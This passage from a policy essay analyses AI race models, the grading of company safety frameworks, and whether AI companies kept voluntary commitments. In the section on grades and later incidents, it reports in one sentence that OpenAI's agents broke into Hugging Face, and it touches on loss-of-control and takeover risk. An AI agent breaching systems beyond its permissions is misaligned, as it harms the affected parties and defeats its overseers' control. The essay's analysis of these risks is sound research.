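Since the arguments pull in both directions, the answer depends on amounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if the careful company stays out. If it enters, the chance is 13% if it ends up leading the field and 23% if a rival does, because the extra competition has made the rivals hurry. If p is the company's chance of leading, then:

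risk after entering = 13% × p + 23% × (1 − p)

Entering brings the risk below 20% only if p, the company's chance of leading, is more than 30%. A company with a 25% chance would raise the risk to 20.5% by entering, even though it would be a much safer leader than anyone else.

Rivals could also copy the company's precautions. If that lowers the risk under their leadership from 23% to 21%, the break-even chance of leading falls to 12.5%. If it lowers the risk to 20%, entering helps however unlikely the company is to lead. Anthropic's "race to the top" theory is largely a claim that Anthropic can reduce the risk under rivals' leadership, so the theory could be right even if Anthropic never leads again.

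The calculation is different for a company that has already entered, because its rivals may not slow back down if it leaves. If the risk after its departure would be 22%, the company should stay as long as its chance of leading is above 10%. On these numbers, a company with a 20% chance of leading should stay, even though it should not have entered.

### How a race erodes precautions

The best-known model of an AI race helps explain why the risk might rise from 20% to 23% when a company enters. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI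 works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, differences in capability matter a lot compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

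Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to it, because a success of its own replaces a rival's. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when:

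s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

When μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each team is less likely to win when it has more rivals, so it has less to lose by taking risks, while the benefit of edging ahead stays the same. Lower enmity reduces that benefit, so teams take more care.

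When every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and accepting defeat is worth s × (1 − e). The runner-up accepts defeat as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. Extra teams raise the risk in this case because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two.

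With μ equal to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster. In the middle column, each team knows only its own capability.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

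In every row of the table, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to skimp on safety. Adding teams can also lower the risk, but only when each team knows its own capability and not its rivals', and ability matters much more than risk-taking. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. This happens because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

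Armstrong and colleagues' model is good evidence that competition can make reasonable people take terrible risks. It is weaker evidence against a careful developer joining the race, because all the teams in the model have the same values. It doesn't include a newcomer who cares more about safety than the others. Still, Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which is close to the opposite of leaving one company to found another.

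The rule that the leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e without risking defeat is a problem for the careful-leader argument. Here e is the runner-up's enmity, so however much the leader cares about safety, it must cut its precautions or risk losing if a hostile rival is close behind. When e is 1, a leader that stays at this limit faces a 20% chance of disaster with a lead of 0.8 and a 70% chance with a lead of 0.3. The 13% in the break-even example is therefore plausible only if the careful company has a large lead.

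### Luck and trailing developers

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption in a similar model of two states, where "decisiveness" determines how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot, and the weaker state may win. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state can gain more by neglecting safety.

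Luck also affects whether secrecy is safer. If both states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and abandon precautions to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is larger and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own. Whether a careful company should reveal how capable its models are therefore depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning, and nobody has a good estimate of that for AI.

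They also consider a race in which the loser can cause a disaster too. This race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's. Each side bears the full burden of its own precautions, but the other gets part of the benefit, so both take too few. AI may well be like this, since a catastrophe could start with the second-best model. In that case, even a careful company with a large lead provides only partial protection.

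### When safety gets cheaper

A careful company might do more good by giving away its safety research than by winning the competition. Robert Trager and co-authors have studied how much of the benefit from sharing this research would remain when companies compete. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains their model, in which companies trade safety against performance.

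Suppose a company would accept a 10% chance of disaster to release an AI model of a certain ability, and a new technique cuts that chance to 5%. The company could release the same model at the lower risk, or build a more capable one and let the risk climb back towards 10%. Economists call the second response risk compensation, and people do it with seat belts and bicycle helmets too. Competition strengthens the incentive to do this, because a company that keeps the whole safety improvement may lose to one that doesn't. In some theoretical models, competition cancels out the safety benefit completely.

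Risk compensation is weaker when companies are already building the most capable systems they can, because extra performance is then very hard to gain. They can't easily turn a safety improvement into a more powerful model, so most of the improvement goes toward making their systems safer. Oddly, this means safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already pushing performance as far as they can. If companies are holding back somewhat, a small safety improvement may just encourage them to hold back less, and only a large one reliably helps.

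Making safety easier to achieve could even increase the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is very unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe take the possibility more seriously for races between states. Competitors that have so far avoided the riskiest technologies may be tempted to start using them if they become somewhat safer.

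*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an idea of how large risk compensation could be. In its example, three identical labs devote half their computing power to making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept working as before, the chance would fall to 63%. Instead, the labs raise the share devoted to capabilities to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66% and competition cancels about a quarter of the benefit. The inputs are illustrative, so the exact fraction means little, but the example shows that risk compensation can reduce the benefit of safety research without eliminating it.

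### Helping the more careful company

Investors, donors and job-seekers who care about safety often favour the developer they consider most responsible. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a similar choice, in which somebody gives one developer cheaper computing power. In the model, each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety, and the more safety-conscious developer is the one that believes safety is harder to achieve.

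Helping a developer usually reduces the risk if it is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but often increases the risk if it is only somewhat more so. A small subsidy lets the favoured developer compete harder, and its rivals may respond by taking less care over safety. With a large enough subsidy, its rivals can hardly compete at all, and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety.

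However, Jensen and colleagues assume that no developer can enter or fully leave the race, so their result applies to supporting existing companies, not to founding a new one. The result also suggests that a single dominant developer might be safest, but they don't model the dangers of giving one company that much power.

### Restraint when rivals can respond

A company could join the frontier and then hold back, in the hope that others follow. In Gan's model of three labs, when one almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three had to obey the same limit, the chance would fall to 6%, so one lab's restraint achieves only about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would.

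Two incentives keep rivals from slowing down more. Each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, and arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the commercial prize. Adding labs strengthens both incentives. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Even if a third lab entered and then almost stopped, the chance would be 57%, slightly higher than with two labs. The comparison is rough because Gan's model changes each lab's share of the danger when the number of labs changes, and it doesn't let a lab persuade others by example.

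In Gan's model, labs also choose one pace and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms care only about profits, which a disaster would end for both.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, both race if the danger is low enough. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and a leader may go somewhat past the safe level but then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A careful company would probably make the most difference in this middle range, where a rival that expects it to hold back has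 less reason to race. Fudenberg and Koh also note that restraint is easier to sustain if firms give some weight to the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide their most capable models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster would each stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out hoping the other will give up first. These results favour openness about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that information was dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they can't use information to catch a rival breaking an agreement.

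A careful company also has to consider how its success affects trailing rivals. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing competitor that is weak or only moderately hostile tends to avoid risky technology unless it catches up. One that is both capable and very hostile may cut corners because it sees no other way to win. People seem to behave similarly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development. A two-person game is only modest evidence about large companies, but it suggests that a careful leader could provoke its rivals into taking risks, and could start taking them itself if it fell behind.

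### What nobody has measured

Nobody has measured any of the numbers in the break-even calculation. These include the chance of catastrophe without the careful company, the company's chance of leading when AI becomes dangerous, how much safer its leadership would be, how much its entry speeds up rivals, and how much its example improves their precautions. Outsiders can look for evidence on some of these, for example by checking whether rivals adopt the company's practices, but such evidence is far from enough to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

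Estimates of the overall danger are judgments, and they vary enormously. Gan takes his 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also cites a forecast of a 25% chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. These figures describe somewhat different events, but they still differ by far more than the two or three percentage points that decide the break-even example. Anyone who claims to know that a company has made the world safer on balance is therefore relying heavily on intuition.

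The models also rely on unmeasured quantities, such as enmity and decisiveness. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of the work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, warns against relying too much on any one model, including theirs. That seems wise, since reasonable changes to the assumptions can reverse the advice on whether to share information or whom to support.

### What the models leave out

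Most of these models either leave out regulation or treat it as something developers don't influence. In reality, a careful company may show lawmakers that a rule is practical, or reassure them that they don't need one. This could matter more than anything the company does with its own AI models. In Gan's example, a common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, so making such a rule ten points more likely would reduce that chance by about seven points. A ten-point drop in the rule's likelihood would increase the risk by the same amount. However, the rule would have to limit speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no such limit, and in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

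Many of the models also end with a single winner, while real developers release one generation of AI systems after another. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) is an exception, because its teams earn money from intermediate products over many rounds. But a disaster in that model harms only the teams that took risks, so it is a poor guide to a catastrophe that harms everyone. A company's chance of leading is harder to define when there are many generations. Being ahead this year helps only if the company is still ahead when AI systems become dangerous, and nobody knows when that will be.

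Leaks make a lead less valuable. Rivals learn from a company's published research, its products and its former employees, and sometimes they steal its secrets. Gan considers the extreme case, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and the labs slow down as much as they would under a common rule. Real leaks are slower and less complete, so a lead still has value. Competitors that take fewer precautions may also obtain a careful company's advances through leaks.

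Finally, these models treat each competitor's values as fixed, but a real company can become less careful as it hires new people, takes on investors or sees a rival catching up. In the original break-even example, suppose that pressure to stay ahead raises the risk under the careful company's leadership from 13% to 18%. The company would then need a 60% chance of leading to justify entering, double the earlier figure. If the risk reached 20%, entering would not be justified even if the company were certain to lead.

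## Grading published safety plans

A company's caution matters a great deal in the race models, and graders try to judge it from what the company has published. They choose criteria for a good safety plan, look for evidence on each one, score the evidence, and usually combine the scores into a total. Their choices at every step can change the result.

### The 2024 rubric

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way to grade frameworks when only four companies had published one. Other researchers had already compared company policies with lists of recommended practices. The rubric added a scale of quality, so that a grader could tell an excellent commitment from a token one. It has seven criteria in three groups:

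- Effectiveness is whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. The criteria are credibility and robustness to uncertainty.
- Adherence is whether the company will follow it. The criteria are how feasible the commitments are, how likely the company is to comply, and whether the staff responsible have enough power.
- Assurance is whether outsiders can check the other two. The criteria are transparency and external scrutiny.

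Effectiveness is close to what the opening section called adequacy, and adherence to follow-through. The rubric doesn't cover net effect.

Twenty-one indicators make the criteria more concrete. One indicator of credibility is whether clear causal pathways connect the parts of the framework to an acceptable level of risk. To judge this, a grader would look for reasons to believe that the company's tests would catch a dangerous ability in time and that its planned safeguards would then be enough. Each criterion gets a grade from A to F, where an A means any further improvement would be marginal and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes.

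Alaga and colleagues distinguish credibility from following best practice. They point out that the ideal framework might rule out training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. If so, a company could do everything its peers recommend and still deserve a poor grade.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. Outside researchers could fill in a survey independently. In a Delphi study, they would also meet to discuss their reasons and could then change their grades. An auditor could read confidential documents and interview key staff. Alaga and colleagues give only sample grades for imaginary frameworks, and they acknowledge that different graders might reach inconsistent results. They also don't weight the seven criteria, which are unlikely to matter equally.

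### From a sentence to a percentage

Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, used a more mechanical method. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored twelve companies on each. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a moderate one, and 100% only for meeting the highest possible standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

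One criterion is whether the company states, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Four companies show how the scoring works:

- Meta received 75%. Its framework lists the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.
- xAI received 50%. It gave figures for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but set no limit for loss of control.
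- Amazon received 25%. It stated no limit, so the scorers inferred one from its description of capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks".
- Google DeepMind received 10%. It referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and set no acceptable level of risk from misalignment.

The scorers then combine the criteria in stages. This one makes up a third of the score for defining a risk limit. That makes up 80% of a larger score, which makes up 35% of one of the four main dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. The criterion's weight in the total is therefore:

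1/3 × 80% × 35% × 25% ≈ 2.3%

Meta scored 65 percentage points higher than Google DeepMind on this criterion, and that lead contributed about 1.5 points to its total. Meta finished with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%, so Google DeepMind would have ranked higher if the two had scored the same on this criterion.

Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score only 54% even if it matched the best published practice among the twelve companies on every criterion. Most companies could still greatly improve their frameworks by copying others.

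The median company scored between 16% and 21% on every dimension, doing slightly better on risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) than on the others. Scores for the best published practices vary much more. They would score 75% for risk governance (who makes decisions and who checks them) but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation (setting limits on risk and measuring against them). Stelling and colleagues suggest that this gap exists because companies can borrow governance practices from banks and nuclear operators, while nobody may yet know how to measure the risk from frontier AI properly. If so, weak governance is mostly a failure to adopt known methods, while weak risk analysis is partly a research problem.

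Scores on individual criteria are often more informative than the totals. None of the twelve companies set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. None committed in its framework to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

Weighted averages can also hide a fatal weakness. A framework that scored perfectly on three dimensions and zero on risk treatment would get 75%, more than twice Anthropic's total, despite containing no safeguards.

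### The AI Safety Index

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety frameworks and on five other domains: risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. It uses 37 indicators in total. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

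The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research, news reports and tests of the companies' models. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the domains they knew best. The experts included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who co-wrote several of the race models in the previous section. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them for each domain. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

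| Company | SaferAI total | Index: safety frameworks | Index: existential safety | Index: overall | Index: overall in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | D+ | 2.66 (C+) | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | D+ | 2.28 (C) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | D | 2.01 (C) | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | F | 1.32 (D+) | D |
| Z.ai | – | D− | F | 0.88 (D−) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− | F | 0.87 (D−) | D− |
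| xAI | 16% | D | F | 0.65 (F) | D |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F | 0.47 (F) | D |
| Mistral | – | F | F | 0.33 (F) | – |

The three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. Anthropic leads every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI ranks first because it tests a wider range of dangers and works with more outside testers.

Existential safety is the weakest domain. It covers a company's strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, its monitoring of models in internal use, its own safety research, and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, which earned their better grades mostly through research. This is harsh, because all three have written at length about how they intend to make advanced AI safe. The reviewers' complaint seems to be that these plans aren't credible.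 One called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate", and another objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention".

Existential safety counts for only a sixth of the overall score. If Anthropic had received zero for it, its overall score would have fallen to about 2.4, which would still have been the highest. For a reader who thinks loss of control is the main danger, the existential safety grade is more useful than the total.

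The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its AI Safety Index in November 2024 and two more in 2025. Since December 2025, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Z.ai, DeepSeek and xAI all received lower letter grades. It is unclear whether OpenAI did too, because its score of 2.28 is listed as a C in the index's table but as a C+ in the accompanying text. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause.

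Some of the movement may come from changes to the index rather than to companies' behaviour. The new edition has two extra indicators, on military use and on how companies respond to safety incidents, and Trager was new to the panel.

### How far the graders agree

SaferAI and the index both cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They rank these five companies in the same order, except that SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a separate scoring project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on some subjects, while the index and AI Lab Watch also give credit for work such as safety research and model documentation.

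This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, for the safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected, although its reviewers chose their own grades. If SaferAI overlooked something important, the Institute's reviewers could easily have overlooked it too.

The graders agree much less about how good the frameworks are. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, which would be a clear fail in most schools, while the index gave it a B− for safety frameworks. This is partly because SaferAI compares companies with what people might expect of a nuclear operator. Reviewers for the index are also supposed to use absolute standards, but each has to decide what a B means. The two assessments also cover different versions of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI graded version 2.2, from before the company dropped its pause commitment, and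 the index graded a later version. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the levels, and neither grade measures how likely a plan is to prevent a catastrophe.

### Weights and confidential grades

The index has no fixed weights within a domain. This lets a reviewer decide that one fatal flaw outweighs several strengths, which SaferAI's formula doesn't allow. The lack of fixed weights also makes some results hard to explain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud hadn't published a safety framework, but they got a D− in that domain because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral hadn't published one either, and they failed.

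Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders also can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Two As and two Fs average to a C, and so do four Cs, but the first set would mean the experts had no shared view of the company. The reviewers' comments show that they did disagree. When companies had disclosed little about governance, some reviewers found almost nothing to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

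Replacing a reviewer could also change the scores. If five people grade each domain and a new reviewer gives every company a full letter less than their predecessor did, each company's domain scores and overall score would fall by 0.2. That is more than half of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, although the ranking wouldn't change because every company would lose the same amount. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank, but the institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

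SaferAI is much more open about its scoring. It publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a reader who finds Meta's 75% too generous can change it and recalculate the total. But all the scorers came from one organisation, and they revised their scores until few disagreements remained. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third with 24%. Even if the scorers were fair to G42, people who help write a framework will naturally include the things they look for when they grade one.

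The index's reviewers have strong views. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor on the panel, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads the advocacy group Encode. Her colleague Nathan Calvin later criticised Anthropic's conduct. Such views probably affect how strictly a reviewer grades, though they don't amount to a conflict of interest. One of the index's indicators records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. This measures agreement with a policy at least as much as safe practice.

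### Disclosure and safety

SaferAI's scores measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for setting capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. A company with excellent practices but a vague framework would score badly.

Google DeepMind's score for having a committee that advises on risk fell when the wording of its framework changed. Version 2.0 named three councils that reviewed safety decisions, while version 3.0 referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The new wording doesn't show whether the councils had stopped meeting. Grading only the framework can also make a score too high. Someone who did so would have given xAI credit for promising to share the results of its tests, but the company then released its Grok 4 model without a system card.

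For 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than the five leading developers scored highest. These companies may have practices that the leaders should copy, or they may find ambitious commitments easy to make because their models are too weak to trigger them.

The index depends less on documents, because it includes safety test results and reports of real harm. But the Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. For example, it can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose enough.

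xAI's fall shows how hard it is to separate the two. The company didn't answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began, so reviewers had less information about it. They also had plenty of substantive complaints, including large gaps in xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities and reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. A reader can't tell how far xAI would have fallen if it had answered the questions.

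A company's silence about its safeguards is still some evidence of poor practice, since a company with good safeguards usually has a reason to describe them. The strength of this evidence depends on local expectations. Chinese developers work under binding rules and official standards, so they may see less need to publish voluntary commitments. The institute gives its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation for this reason, but they still have to guess at undisclosed practices.

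Grading also brings out useful information that would otherwise stay private. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its external testing related to internal use of its models. It said outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, which gave the reviewers something specific to criticise. Companies that ignored the question avoided that criticism, so graders need to penalise silence enough that companies are better off answering.

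### Grades and later incidents

The index doesn't test whether companies with better grades go on to have fewer serious incidents, which would be the obvious way to validate its grades. Past incidents are a factor in a company's grade, but that doesn't show whether earlier grades predicted them. Stelling and colleagues leave the question of whether strong commitments go along with strong practice to future research.

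The one prominent case since the summer index closed is discouraging. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment on evidence up to 3 June, and in July its agents broke into Hugging Face. This doesn't show that the grade was wrong, because the grade was only a C+ and OpenAI has unusually capable models. A more careless company with weaker models might never have had such an incident.

A fair test would have to account for how capable each company's models are, how widely the company uses them, and how readily it admits failures. With nine companies and few serious incidents, the test would probably be inconclusive for years.

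The reviewers had told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before it used them widely, instead of afterwards. The Hugging Face breach exposed a similar weakness, which suggests that readers can learn more from the reviewers' comments than from their grades.

### Reasons for the gaps

Companies have defended several of the omissions that lowered their scores. Karnofsky made a more general defence in 2024, arguing that the field is too young for the standards of aviation. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage, but reply that a company could score 54% by adopting practices its peers have already published. That is a good reply to a company that scores 18%, but it doesn't show that any company could soon reach 90%.

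Some companies leave gaps in their plans because, they say, particular risks are too poorly understood. Cohere left out the danger of AI that acts or copies itself autonomously, saying that research on it lacks mature methods and clear threat models. Google DeepMind described its thresholds for misalignment as exploratory, and therefore set no limit on acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues agree that the uncertainty may be reasonable, but argue that these gaps prevent outsiders from judging how prepared a company is for what could be the worst dangers. Their argument is the better one, because a company that can't yet measure a risk can still state what would make it stop.

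The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors accept weaker safeguards. Several frameworks therefore let a company take its rivals' behaviour into account. SaferAI gives lower grades for this, because standards can fall across the industry if every company does it. One company can't solve this problem by improving the wording of its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the companies may need a way to coordinate.

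Companies also have a legal reason to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so every precise promise creates a possible violation. Stelling and colleagues reply that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability. But the law does not penalise a company for declining to make a clear promise, so public grades are one of the few pressures on companies to be specific.

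## Comparing promises with later conduct

When a company does make a clear promise, outsiders can check whether the company kept it. They should record the promise's exact wording and date, then decide what would count as breaking it, and only then look at what the company did. The order matters because someone who already knows the outcome can usually interpret the promise to fit it. If the crossing warden from the opening section promised to be outside the school "every morning", parents should decide whether 8:20 is too late before they find out when the warden arrived.

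A promise can't always be judged as kept or broken. The company may have withdrawn it before it came due, the situation it covers may not have arisen, or the public may not know enough to tell. Several well-known disputes about AI companies are really about withdrawn promises or missing information.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish safety information. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies using what each had disclosed by the end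 of 2024.

The commitments were too vague to score directly, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and wrote criteria for each. For example, to get credit for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name the team and show that the team had adequate resources or authority. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole group settled their disagreements.

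The two scorers agreed 76% of the time, which is only moderate, because about half the final answers were "yes" and two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers also refined their criteria as they went along instead of settling them all in advance. But they published a justification for each of the 480 scores, so readers can check them.

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%.

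Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company got credit for helping citizens understand AI.

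Some high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those without audio or image models automatically got full marks. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, though it may have done so. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Still, for each security indicator, at least one company disclosed enough to get credit, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

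A high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything, either, because a company can score well by promising to continue what it already does. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the group that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments.

### Late and missing safety reports

Google and OpenAI had promised to publish safety reports for "all new significant model public releases". In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

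Google probably didn't break the wording of its promise. Transformer acknowledges the argument that the commitments never required Google to publish a report alongside the model. But the report Google eventually published was thin at first, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on which models the promise covered. The July 2023 text applied to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" and named GPT-4 as part of that frontier. If "current" means as of July 2023, GPT-4.1 was covered and OpenAI broke its promise. If the frontier moves as rivals release better models, GPT-4.1 wasn't covered, because stronger models were already available when it came out. But on that reading, a company in second place would never have to report on anything, which can't be what the White House wanted.

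Both companies defeated the purpose of the commitment, which was to let the public see how a model had performed in safety tests. A commitment's wording determines whether a company broke it, but its purpose is a better guide to how much the lapse matters. Some worrying conduct breaks no promise. Obsolete also cites a *Financial Times* report from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. That could be more dangerous than a missing document, but it would be a breach only if OpenAI had promised a minimum testing time.

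### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to operate and copy themselves autonomously. Since nobody had built anything more dangerous than that, Anthropic left the higher levels undefined but promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". A more detailed passage required it to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, so that it would not have to set a standard when it already had a model that might fail it.

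In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete reported the same day that Anthropic had not publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the 2023 promise had also covered detailed tests to warn that a model was approaching ASL-4, and that the current policy still didn't contain them.

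Anthropic had withdrawn the promise on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of the policy, 52 days before it released the model. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come in discrete levels, so it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This reason is sensible, because a model can be dangerous in biology but harmless in other areas, and a single scale of levels describes such a model badly.

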